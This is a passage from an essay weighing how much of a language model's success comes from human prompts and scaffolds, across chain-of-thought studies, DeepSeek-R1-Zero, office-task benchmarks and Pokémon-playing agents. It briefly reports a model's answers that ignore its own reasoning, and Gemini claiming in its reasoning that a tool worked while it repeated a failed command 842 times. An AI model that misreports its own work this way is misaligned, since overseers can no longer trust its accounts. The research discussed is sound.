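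The method called the model twice. The first call produced the reasoning, and a program then pasted that reasoning into a second prompt, which ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This is already a small form of self-prompting, since the model's own text steers its next step. But people wrote the sentence that triggered the reasoning and the code that made the second call.

The low starting scores come from prompts that left out the line but ended with words like "The answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. The 17.7% is a fair measure of how well it did that, but it may understate how well the model would have done if it had been given only the task and left free to reply as it liked.

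### A line found by a model

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, a program that uses a model to search for good instructions. The program gives a model some inputs with the right outputs and has it propose instructions that could have produced them. It then scores each proposal by how well a model does when following it, and keeps the best. On 24 small language tasks, the instructions it found worked at least as well as ones people had written.

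To improve on Kojima's line, Zhou and colleagues collected reasoning that the model had written in response to it and discarded any that led to a wrong answer. They then searched for a new line that made the remaining reasoning as likely as possible. The best line was "Let's work this out in a step by step way", followed by a few words about making sure that the answer is right. It brought small gains on both sets of problems. The table compares its scores with those that Kojima and colleagues measured on the same model.

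| What text-davinci-002 received with the question | Who wrote it | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a cue to give the answer | People | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | People | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | People | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| The line from the automatic search | A model, in a search that people designed | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | People | 93.0% | 48.7% |

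People contributed more to the line in the fourth row than its wording suggests, so the model deserves credit for little besides that wording. They required the line to start with "Let's", started from reasoning that their own colleagues' line had produced, and filtered that reasoning with an answer key, which is much more help than a tutor who only says "not that one". The search also ran once, before the test, so the model wasn't finding the line itself as it worked on each problem.

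In the rest of the table, the full set of worked examples raised the lowest MultiArith score by 75.3 percentage points, and a single line with no arithmetic in it raised that score by 61. On GSM8K, the gains were 38.3 and 30.3 points. The single line achieved about four-fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks, which suggests that the model could already do most of the reasoning and mainly failed to begin it.

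### Chains without a request

If that is right, a model should sometimes begin a chain of thought without being told to. Wang and Zhou (2024) looked for such cases in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. Their prompt contained only the question, in a plain question-and-answer format. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring next token. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate answer from each of the ten highest-scoring first tokens, then let the model continue greedily.

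In one question, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The greedy answer, $60, was wrong. Most of the other openings also led straight to a number, but the tenth, "We can calculate", led to a calculation of the prices and the correct answer, $64.

A user without an answer key still has to know which of the ten to believe. Wang and Zhou noticed that the model was much more certain of its answer after a chain, and they measured this by the margin

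Δ = the average, over the tokens of the answer, of p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token).

For the glasses, Δ was 0.029 on the greedy path and 0.994 on the path with the chain. Choosing the path with the largest Δ raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-2 Large, a later Google model, from 34.8% to 63.2%. Drawing ten answers at random and taking the most common one gave only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began by answering directly. With Kojima's line and greedy decoding, the model got 75.1%, so the human instruction still worked better.

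The chain of thought was therefore an option open to the model, but not a very available one. The model was still much better placed than Nora in front of her safe, because its first ten openings included a good one and its own certainty usually indicated which one. But Wang and Zhou had to write the rule that acted on that certainty.

Their method helped much less on artificial puzzles. With four possible flips of the coin, PaLM-2 Large went from 48% to 55%, hardly better than guessing. It could usually find a correct chain when the solution took one or two steps, but it struggled with three or more. Wang and Zhou conclude that the model does learn from worked examples on such puzzles, for instance to write down the state of the puzzle after every step. So a human prompt may bring out an ability the model already has on one task but teach it a new method on another, and the prompter deserves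 more of the credit in the second case.

### Training the habit

Wang and Zhou also looked at models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, partly on worked reasoning. In these models, most of the reasoning chains had already moved up to the few most likely openings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to find out whether training could produce the habit without human reasoning to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the model.

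DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights according to rewards for what it produces. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and a program gave each one a reward r:

r = accuracy reward + format reward.

The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, which the program compared with the known solution or, for code, ran against a set of tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers, ahead of the answer. Nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. The program then compared each output with the others for the same question:

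advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer, which earns one point each. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct outputs, including the reasoning, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and none has an advantage over the others. The method therefore has to start from what the model already does some of the time. As the model improves, it can begin to learn from harder questions.

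R1-Zero's chains of thought were partly prompted by people. Every training prompt contained a human-written template explaining that the assistant first thinks about the reasoning and then gives the answer. People also chose the questions and supplied the solutions, but they deliberately left out any advice on how to reason.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With a vote among several answers, it reached 86.7%. The template was presumably the same before and after training, so it can't explain the rise. The text that the model wrote after the template did change. Its chains became much longer, and it began to check its results and try other approaches. In one chain, after squaring an equation twice and getting a complicated expression with fourth powers, it wrote "Wait,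 wait", went back to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek found that the word "wait" suddenly became more common at one stage of training.

That "wait" is closer to what Leo mutters over his blocks than "Let's think step by step" is. The model wrote it at a point nobody had chosen in advance, and then changed direction.

People contributed more to R1, the model that followed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and later added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's problem-solving scores.

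### What an instruction still adds

Once a model reasons by habit, telling it to do so should make little difference. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Models already trained to reason gained only marginally from being told to think step by step, and they took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. The gains were largest for models that didn't work step by step by default.

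By mid-2025, the prompter gap for this technique had nearly closed in reasoning models, so a user who knew the famous line no longer had much advantage over one who didn't. Other prompts could still matter, because a hint like the bookkeeper's supplies an idea that a model may not think of, even when it reasons at length.

Instructing a model to reason also helps little on tasks that don't benefit from reasoning in words. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than a hundred papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The large gains were almost all in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, models did about equally well with and without a chain of thought unless the question or response contained an equals sign. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), found no overall gain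 on abstract pattern puzzles with that year's models, including GPT-4. The models wrote out their reasoning when asked, but it wasn't good enough to improve their results.

### Examples that have to match

Some researchers thought that the gains from chain of thought had come mostly from the worked examples. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, gave models simple problems about stacking blocks, and varied how general the worked examples were and how tall the stacks had to be. The examples helped noticeably only when they were very specific to the type of problem, and the benefit faded quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. If the models had learned a general procedure, a few more blocks should not have mattered so much.

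Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) reached a similar conclusion about agents in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting*. In ReAct prompting, a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. The researchers systematically altered the example prompts and found that neither the alternation nor the content of the thoughts made much difference. Performance depended mostly on how closely the examples resembled the task, and people had to supply such closely matching examples.

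The early papers contain signs of the same thing. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a commonsense quiz instead of arithmetic ones, its score on MultiArith fell from 88.2% to 27.0%. Wei and colleagues showed PaLM how to join the last letters of two words. It then did this almost perfectly for two words and 94.8% of the time for three, but only 63.0% for four.

These results justify giving the people who wrote the examples a large share of the credit for many successes between 2022 and 2024. But newer models have overcome the limits that the results suggested. R1-Zero's template contained no worked examples. On block stacking itself, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved about 98% of the standard problems without examples.

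A sceptic could argue, with some reason, that the training problems have taken over the role of the examples. R1-Zero practised on mathematics, code and logic, the AIME is a mathematics exam, and DeepSeek admits the model was weak at writing and general questions. But people also learn mathematics by practising on similar problems, and nobody had to find a matching example for each new question.

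### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin have an account of what these prompts do. In their view, solved examples (among other things) get a model to try the task in hand when it might otherwise do something else. Chain of thought doesn't affect whether the model tries, but makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Leaving coincidences aside, one can write this as

P(success) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries).

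The scores in the table mostly support them. After eight solved arithmetic problems, text-davinci-002 was surely attempting arithmetic, yet it got only 33.8% right on MultiArith. Adding the reasoning to the examples raised its score to 93.0%, and nearly all of that increase must come from the second factor. Worked examples can affect both factors at once, though, and the ones that reversed the list also taught a method.

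A more serious difficulty is that the second factor contains a choice. A model that is trying to solve a problem may answer at once or write out the steps. If it writes out the steps with probability q, then

P(succeeds, given that it tries) = q × (success rate with steps) + (1 − q) × (success rate without).

"Let's think step by step" raises q, the share of attempts in which the model writes out the steps, and it need not change the success rate with or without them. As a rough illustration, take text-davinci-002's 78.7% and 17.7% on MultiArith as those two rates. The model would succeed 23.8% of the time if q were 10%, and 75.6% if q were 95%. Harding and Sharadin would say that the instruction made the model better at the task when it tried. That is true, but it is more accurate to say that a person chose the plan. Wang and Zhou's experiment favours this description, because the model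 could already produce the chains they found without being asked for them.

This affects how much credit the model should get. When Kojima and colleagues added their line, they made a choice that the model rarely made for itself. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the model makes that choice without being told. In R1-Zero, it must also have improved the reasoning, because the score rose fivefold while the template stayed the same.

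Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so R1-Zero's ability to solve AIME problems doesn't automatically count as an ability of DeepSeek's original model. They allow that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that it was already there. But DeepSeek's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, which comes to more than five million attempts, so much of the ability was probably new.

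### Starting unasked

Suppose a model is given only a problem, with no template or instruction to reason, and starts a chain of thought anyway. Nobody else chose that opening, so it is the model's own option in the sense the argument requires. The habit came from training, but so did Leo's. There are still two reasons not to overstate the significance of this.

A model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, published in October 2026, explains that the model first writes reasoning from the question, then generates the answer from the question and the reasoning together. Since the question is still in the prompt, the model can answer from it directly and ignore the reasoning. The paper cites earlier work in which models did roughly this, for instance by making a mistake in the reasoning and still giving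 the right answer. One can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by substituting different reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

The other reason is that a habit isn't much of a choice. A model that writes a chain of thought before every answer will do so on the mathematics problems where Sprague and colleagues found large gains, and also on the many other questions where they found almost none. On the mathematics problems, it benefits from a good plan without having judged that the plan suits the problem.

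The model's steps inside the chain are better evidence. The template contained an instruction to reason, but it could not have contained one to abandon that particular equation after squaring it twice. R1-Zero's decision to go back depended on the problem and on how the work was going, so it shows the model choosing among its own options more than the first line of the chain does.

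## Subgoals written by the agent and subgoals written by people

R1-Zero chose its next steps inside a single chain of thought. Agents that work for longer also have to choose whole tasks. Researchers can judge fairly directly how well they do this by running the same agent twice, once on subgoals it writes for itself and once on subgoals written by a person. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of the prompter gap.

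### An agent that chose its own tasks

Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, was one of the first agents to set its own tasks. The game has no fixed goal. Players dig up materials and make tools from them, and each better tool (wood, then stone, iron and diamond) lets them reach rarer materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built the agent around GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, without training the model further.

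Voyager uses GPT-4 for three jobs. As the "curriculum", GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's situation, including what it is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed, and proposes the next task. As the programmer, it writes a short program to carry out the task in the game. As the critic, it checks what the agent now has against the task and suggests a correction if the task isn't complete. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds of programming and checking, the agent moves on to another.

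When the critic accepts a result, Voyager's scaffold saves the program and a description of it in a skill library. For each new task, the scaffold adds the five saved programs with the most relevant descriptions to the prompt, so a program for smelting iron can become one step in a program for making armour. Voyager therefore writes a growing part of its own later prompts. The instructions people wrote for it stay fixed, whereas some later agents also rewrite their scaffold during play.

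In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the next best agent, a version of AutoGPT that Wang and colleagues had rebuilt with GPT-4. AutoGPT also divided its goal into its own subgoals, but it collected only 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs. Both agents used the same network, so the people who designed Voyager's scaffold deserve the credit for most of the difference.

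Wang and colleagues removed or replaced Voyager's parts one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the critic, the agent found 73% fewer items. Without the skill library, it made little progress in the later stages. With a random curriculum, which drew each task from a list of 101 items, it found 93% fewer items. Voyager had obtained every item on that list in other runs, so all the tasks were possible, but the random curriculum set them in a bad order, and an agent that tries to make iron armour before it has a pickaxe will fail.

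A curriculum written by a person did worse than GPT-4's. This apparent negative prompter gap may come from how the comparison was set up. The human curriculum was a list of ten tasks that began with three logs and ended with one diamond, while the agent was scored on how many different items it obtained. Someone aiming for that score would have written a longer and more varied list. GPT-4 also saw the agent's situation before proposing each task, which the author of a fixed list could not. A fairer comparison would have used an experienced player who watched the game and chose each task as it came up.

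GPT-4's order was far better than chance, but some of the credit for it belongs to the prompts. Before GPT-4 proposed or programmed anything, Wang and colleagues had already given it:

- the goal of discovering as many different things as possible
- the advice that the next task should be new, not too hard, and a step towards rarer materials and better tools
- a fixed form for tasks, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]", and a ban on building, planting, trading and digging shelters
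- a worked example in which a player with an empty inventory goes to chop down a tree
- for the first few tasks, a shortened inventory that showed little besides wood, coal, a furnace and basic tools
- later on, background answers about the game from GPT-3.5, which could look things up in a Minecraft wiki
- the hints that iron ore is usually underground and pigs are usually on the surface
- ready-made functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting

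Most of this is general advice that a tutor might give a beginner. It would push almost any player from wood towards diamond, so Wang and colleagues share the credit for the overall direction. But it didn't specify whether an agent in a desert should go for sand, cactus or iron next, and GPT-4 made that choice from what it knew about the game. GPT-4 also made mistakes that nobody had prompted, such as sometimes proposing to make a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

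### Guiding and informing

Voyager needed another kind of help to build a house. The version of GPT-4 it used could not process images, so people looked at the half-finished building and told the agent what was wrong with it. Better planning would not have let GPT-4 find these faults itself.

A plan *guides* an agent when it picks out a course the agent could have found from what it already had, and *informs* an agent when it contains facts the agent lacked. The locksmith informed Nora by reading out the combination, whereas a friend who suggested looking through the address book would have guided her. If an agent does better with a human plan because the plan guides it, the agent was planning badly by itself. But an improvement that comes from new facts isn't evidence of bad planning, because even the best planner would have needed them.

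Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 computer-security exercises, scores agents on each exercise twice, once with only the task description and once with subtasks written by people. The subtasks are questions that lead towards the solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the exercises unguided and 17.5% with subtasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% unguided and 15% with subtasks. With subtasks, GPT-4o solved two more exercises and Claude one fewer, which is too small a difference to conclude anything about either model's planning.

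The design is still good because it keeps the model and the exercises the same and changes only who wrote the subgoals. But it doesn't separate the effect of guiding the model from the effect of giving it information. Even a question can give information. For example, anyone who is asked which line of a file contains the mistake learns that there is a mistake and that it is in that file.

### Office work with and without a human plan

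*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company ServiceNow, reports a much larger comparison. It tests agents in a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 tools, on 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources, IT support and email. In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case, assign the case to a colleague and put that colleague in the right support group. A script then checks the final state of the databases against 5.3 conditions on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks.

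The people who made up the tasks also wrote the human plans. An annotator invented a situation, added whatever data it needed to the simulated databases, wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out by hand, recording every action and its result. The annotator also explained the plan in ordinary language, with reasons for the order of the steps and references to the company's rules, and wrote the script that would check the agent's work. So the annotator had seen the solution succeed and knew exactly what the script required.

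Malay and colleagues tested the plans in the three hardest areas: customer service, IT support and human resources. They gave three weaker models plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then plans from people. They also tested Sonnet with no separate plan, with a plan it wrote before starting, and with the human plan. The table shows averages across the three areas.

| Model carrying out the task | No separate plan | Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human plan | Gain from the human plan |
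|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 26.7% | 48.5% | 29.9 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.2% | 18.3% | 35.3% | 26.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.6% | 14.9% | 29.3% | 22.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.3% | 26.8 points |

Malay and colleagues report gains of 14 to 35 percentage points from a human plan, a range that covers the three weaker models across the separate areas. Sonnet gained 39 points in customer service, from 16.7% to 55.7%. All four models gained most in customer service and least in IT support. Sonnet still failed two-thirds of the IT support tasks with a human plan, so planning can't have been its only difficulty there.

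Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, yet with a human plan it completed more tasks than Sonnet did with its own plan. It also did slightly better than Qwen3-30B. Malay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more inclined to depart from a plan they are given. Ranking the models only by success under the best plan would put the smallest of the four above one several times its size.

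Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck, and part of the gap clearly supports them. When Sonnet had to write a detailed plan before acting, its average rose by 8 points, about a quarter of what the human plan added. Sonnet received no new information about the task, only the instruction to plan first, which was the contribution of whoever wrote the scaffold. Letting a model write more reasoning had a similar effect. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completed 1.1% of the customer service tasks with a small allowance for reasoning and 16.3% with a large one.

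Adding more structure didn't help. When the scaffold split Sonnet's plan into subtasks and gave each one to a separate copy of the model, the average score fell to about 18%, slightly below the score with no plan. This was probably because each step depended so much on the ones before it.

### What the human plans contained

The other 22 points are harder to interpret. Sonnet wrote its plan before using any tools, while the annotator wrote one after designing and completing the task. In the help article task, the request doesn't mention that the article is out of use and must be republished before the agent can attach it, or that the support group doesn't exist yet. An annotator who has already done the task can include steps to fix both problems in the plan.

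An agent can discover such things by looking, however, and deciding when to look is part of planning. In one IT support task, the agent has to link a new help article to the incident with a given number, but two incidents have that number. Sonnet's search returned the wrong one, and Sonnet linked the article to it even though its status, description and assignee did not match the request. A human plan would have included the right incident, but a careful planner would also have checked the search result and found the right one. It is fairer to count this as a failure of planning than as a lack of information.

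*Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's checks require values that neither the task nor the company's rules provide, or test fields that the tools' documentation doesn't mention. An agent without a plan could pass those checks only by guessing. If the annotator's plan contained the missing value, the gain on that task did not come from planning. *Learning by Doing* removes such checks and reports scores with and without them, but the comparison with human plans predates this correction.

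Malay and colleagues' task selection may also have widened the gap. They ran draft tasks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and discarded the trivial ones. This favored tasks that models found hard without a human plan, while no similar filter removed tasks that were easy with one.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Reviewers checked that each task was clear and complete without outside knowledge. In all of these tests, agents also received a preselected set of the tools the task needed, which is a considerable hint. To test how much this hint helped, Malay and colleagues added up to 15 irrelevant tools that looked suitable. Sonnet's scores stayed about the same, so knowing in advance which tools to use had apparently not helped it much.

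Many failures also came from agents breaking rules they had been given at the start. In the run with the help article, the agent found the article, republished it, created the missing group and added the colleague. But it did not change the case's status to "pending", which its instructions required whenever anyone attached an article. Although the agent had discovered every hidden fact, the run counted as a complete failure because it met only four of the five conditions. A plan that mentioned the rule would have guided the agent without giving it any new information.

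That case also shows why the gap in completed tasks can exaggerate how badly a model plans, because one reminder can turn a failure into a success. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, runs its own version of the benchmark in a different scaffold. According to its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), the leading model in July, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks.

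Models have improved since the original test, although 51% and 37.4% are hard to compare exactly because the scaffold changed and the set of tasks is slightly different. At the start of December, Fable 5 still led Artificial Analysis' running leaderboard, the *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. The leaderboard doesn't test models with human plans, so the gap for current models could be smaller than Sonnet 4.5's, or just as large if they have also become better at following plans.

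### Separating the facts from the plan

One could measure the two kinds of help separately. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) does something like this with questions about a piece of business software. In one condition the prompt contains the relevant facts from the manual, and in another it contains the conclusion that follows from them. Comparing the two shows whether a model fails to recall the facts or to reason from them.

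For office tasks, the equivalent would be to give an agent everything the annotator had discovered about the databases, but no plan. The gain from a human plan would then divide into two parts:

gain = (success with the facts − success alone) + (success with the full plan − success with the facts).

The first bracketed expression measures how much the plan informs the agent, and the second measures how much it guides the agent. Suppose Sonnet completed 30% (an invented figure) of the customer service tasks when it had only the facts. About 13 of its 39 points would then come from information and about 26 from guidance. Information and guidance overlap somewhat, because a list of relevant facts also suggests what to do. If the list includes an article that is out of use, the agent can guess that it needs to republish the article.

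Malay and colleagues report no test of this kind, and other researchers would have trouble running one on the same plans. The *EnterpriseOps-Gym* dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has fields for each task's prompts, tools and checks, but no field for the human-written plan.

Another approach is to let agents collect the missing knowledge themselves. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned after each task whether it had passed, reviewed what it had done and wrote notes for later tasks. It could also change its own standing instructions. On the office tasks, success fell slightly, from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. Because the databases' contents change between tasks, facts from one task are seldom useful in the next. General lessons, such as to check every search result against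 the request, are guidance and should carry over, but these models either didn't write them down or didn't benefit from them.

So a good part of the 22 points plausibly reflects weak planning, at least for Sonnet 4.5 and the weaker models, but nobody yet knows how large that part is. Only the 8 points that Sonnet gained by planning first clearly involved no new facts.

### Telling an agent that the task is possible

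An agent given a human plan also learns that somebody believes the task can be done. That a task can be done isn't obvious in the simulated company, where 30 of the 1,150 tasks are impossible and the agent is supposed to refuse them. The best model refused without causing any damage only 53.9% of the time.

In June 2026, researchers tested what such an assurance is worth by itself. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to discover the tastes of a hidden judge. The agent wrote a prompt, a smaller model wrote poems from it, and the judge scored the poems. The agent could then revise its prompt and try again until it had used up a fixed number of scores, set between 100 and 10,000. Its result depended on how well its final prompt did. The judge was also Opus 4.6, in five versions with different preferences.

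Some agents were told, in a short extra passage, that the task could be learned from the scores, that some prompt would earn about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a prompt earning about 4 was far from the best. Others received general search advice, such as to keep trying different ideas and to compare good poems with bad ones. Some received both.

The assurance helped substantially when the agent could request 1,000 scores. The effect was even larger with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in place of Opus. The assurance alone roughly tripled GPT-5.5's result, from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. With Opus, the assurance and the search advice together led the agent to learn more from each score without requesting more of them. With the largest budget, it wrote about 1.3 times as much text and requested slightly fewer scores.

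A change to the scaffold increased the effect. Whenever an agent submitted its work, the scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy, which received a summary and all the earlier results. With this change and both passages, the agent's results roughly doubled at every budget. Telling the agent to work harder after each submission was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it wrote that it had run out of useful ideas or already had the best prompt, though on average it had more than half of its budget left.

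The assurance contained nothing about the judge's tastes, so the agent deserves credit for discovering those itself. But the agent did learn from it that higher scores were possible. Without that information, an agent that has reached 4 can't tell whether it is halfway up the scale or close to the highest score anyone could get. Stopping there therefore isn't clearly a mistake, and some of the gain came from the information. The unused budget also suggests weak judgement, because the agent could have kept testing whether it could score higher.

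Students taking an examination have the same assurance. The researchers could offer it honestly because they had designed the task and knew that high scores were possible. The shop owner with the ledger could too, because her totals differed and there had to be an error somewhere. With an unsolved problem, nobody can promise this, and the agent has to decide for itself how long to keep trying. On one of the 30 impossible tasks in the simulated company, the promise would be false and would encourage the agent to go ahead when it should refuse.

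## Pokémon: from a scaffold people refined to one the model refined

Children have been finishing Pokémon games since 1996, so an agent doesn't need to be told that it is possible. The player explores a large map, talks to people, solves puzzles, and collects creatures called Pokémon to use in turn-based battles. Beating the leader of each "gym" earns a badge, and the main story ends with battles against the "Elite Four" and a Champion. Finishing the game takes many thousands of steps, so an agent depends heavily on its plans and notes.

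Voyager's human-written instructions stayed the same while it played. Developers of Pokémon agents kept rewriting their agents' instructions as they saw what went wrong, and later had the model do some of the rewriting.

### Helpers written by a person

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon, in which the company's Claude models play Pokémon Red. On 28 March, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

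Zhang describes his scaffold on the project's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Before each move it took a screenshot, laid a grid over it, and sent it to Gemini with some data from the game's memory, such as the player's position. It also supplied a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. Zhang wrote prompts for three helpers, each of which was another instance of Gemini:

- Pathfinder planned routes through complicated areas by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning.
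- Boulder Puzzle Strategist worked out where to push the boulders in a cave near the end of the game.
- Guidance Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns, criticised them, and suggested what to do next from what the model remembered about the game.

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* points out that Gemini chose when to call the first two. Gemini also worked out each route and each sequence of pushes itself. But Zhang saw that routes and boulders needed special attention. His prompt for the boulder helper also described the physics of the puzzle and the form the solution should take, according to a passage from Google's report reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without the helper, so Zhang mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

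He changed the scaffold throughout the first run. When he noticed that Gemini was inventing routes between floors, he edited the prompt to discourage it from planning them. He added Pathfinder on 14 April, and it got Gemini through a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an analysis from that month, reports that he had also told Gemini directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but that Gemini left anyway.

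Zhang says he gave Gemini only one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice because of a bug in the game. The instruction about the maze is close to a second. Even a general tool can be a considerable hint if the developer adds it after watching where the agent gets stuck.

Zhang began a second run on 22 May, keeping the scaffold fixed and wiping the agent's memory. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run, even though it also went through an optional dungeon it had skipped before. Google's report calls the second run fully autonomous, which is fair for the run itself. But the scaffold contained everything Zhang had learned from the first run, so he deserves some of the credit for the second. Part of the improvement may also have come from using a later preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

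### Why Zhang warned against comparing the streams

In late April 2025, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude and had used about a third as many actions. But the two models had different tools and received different information, so Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

Both models had trouble reading the screen. Gemini got more detailed labels and the text map, while Claude got a tool that would walk it to any valid square in view. When somebody on Reddit asked why Gemini was doing so much better, Zhang replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." Hershey had deliberately avoided building the best possible scaffold for Claude, so part of the difference between the streams came from their developers' different goals.

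### Helpers written by the model

For his next two games, Zhang removed the helpers he had written and gave Gemini general tools. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these runs. Gemini could write and run code, edit a notepad, and define new helpers by writing prompts for them. In August 2025, it used these tools to beat the Elite Four on hard mode in Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. It finished Pokémon Crystal in November.

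Gemini wrote its own route planners and battle advisers without being told which helpers to write. In Crystal, it worked through a switch puzzle by writing a truth table in its notepad. In Yellow Legacy, it reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth attempt. While trying to beat the Elite Four, it kept rewriting its battle adviser's prompt, which began as a long chain of checks on whether a Pokémon would survive, shrank to a compact version and then grew again. Eventually Gemini wrote a main adviser that passed questions to five narrower checks.

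This is self-prompting on a large scale, because the prompts steered later battles. It is harder to say how much each revision helped, because Karten and colleagues measured how complicated the prompts were and rely on the eventual victory as evidence that the prompts were good.

Gemini could also mislead itself. In August 2025 it tried to fly to the Power Plant, which the game doesn't allow. It kept overshooting in a menu, so it deleted one of its tools, wrote another to handle the menu, and added a note to trust the new tool's output. To run the tool, it had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons, but it put "Down" there instead, so the scaffold pressed Down and never ran the tool. Gemini sent the same command 842 times while writing in its reasoning that the tool was working. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, and ended only when Gemini had scrolled through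 every city on the list.

The model was mostly responsible for the failure, because it wrote a bad note and then followed it. The people who designed the awkward command format were partly responsible too, just as they would have shared the credit if the tool had worked.

People also kept improving the scaffold during this period. They watched the stream and edited the system prompt and the ready-made functions. Between runs, they repaired faults that Gemini had not fixed itself. One recurring fault was acting on unchecked assumptions. In Crystal, for example, the agent spent days on the switch puzzle because it had skipped a conversation containing the hint it needed.

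Crystal allowed a fairer comparison than the one between Gemini and Claude, because two Gemini models played it in the same scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They differed most in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Both struggled there, but Gemini 3 Pro eventually ran out of safer ideas, stepped into a pit and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck because of a series of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge. This difference can't be due to the scaffold, though each model was also using helpers it had written itself.

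### One scaffold for several models

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the contributions of model and scaffold more systematically in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. Their agents had to get from the start of Pokémon Emerald to the first gym badge, passing 15 milestones on the way. The team built an expert scaffold with a pathfinding program, a source of reference knowledge, a high-level route plan, and helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives.

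Five leading models used this scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Because the models shared a scaffold, the differences in their times are evidence about the models, or at least about how well each works with that scaffold.

Without a scaffold, leading models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. Scaffolds designed for programming, such as Claude Code, also did badly because the agents lost track of where they were in the game. The people who wrote the expert scaffold therefore seemed to deserve much of the credit for any progress.

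### A refiner that reads recent play

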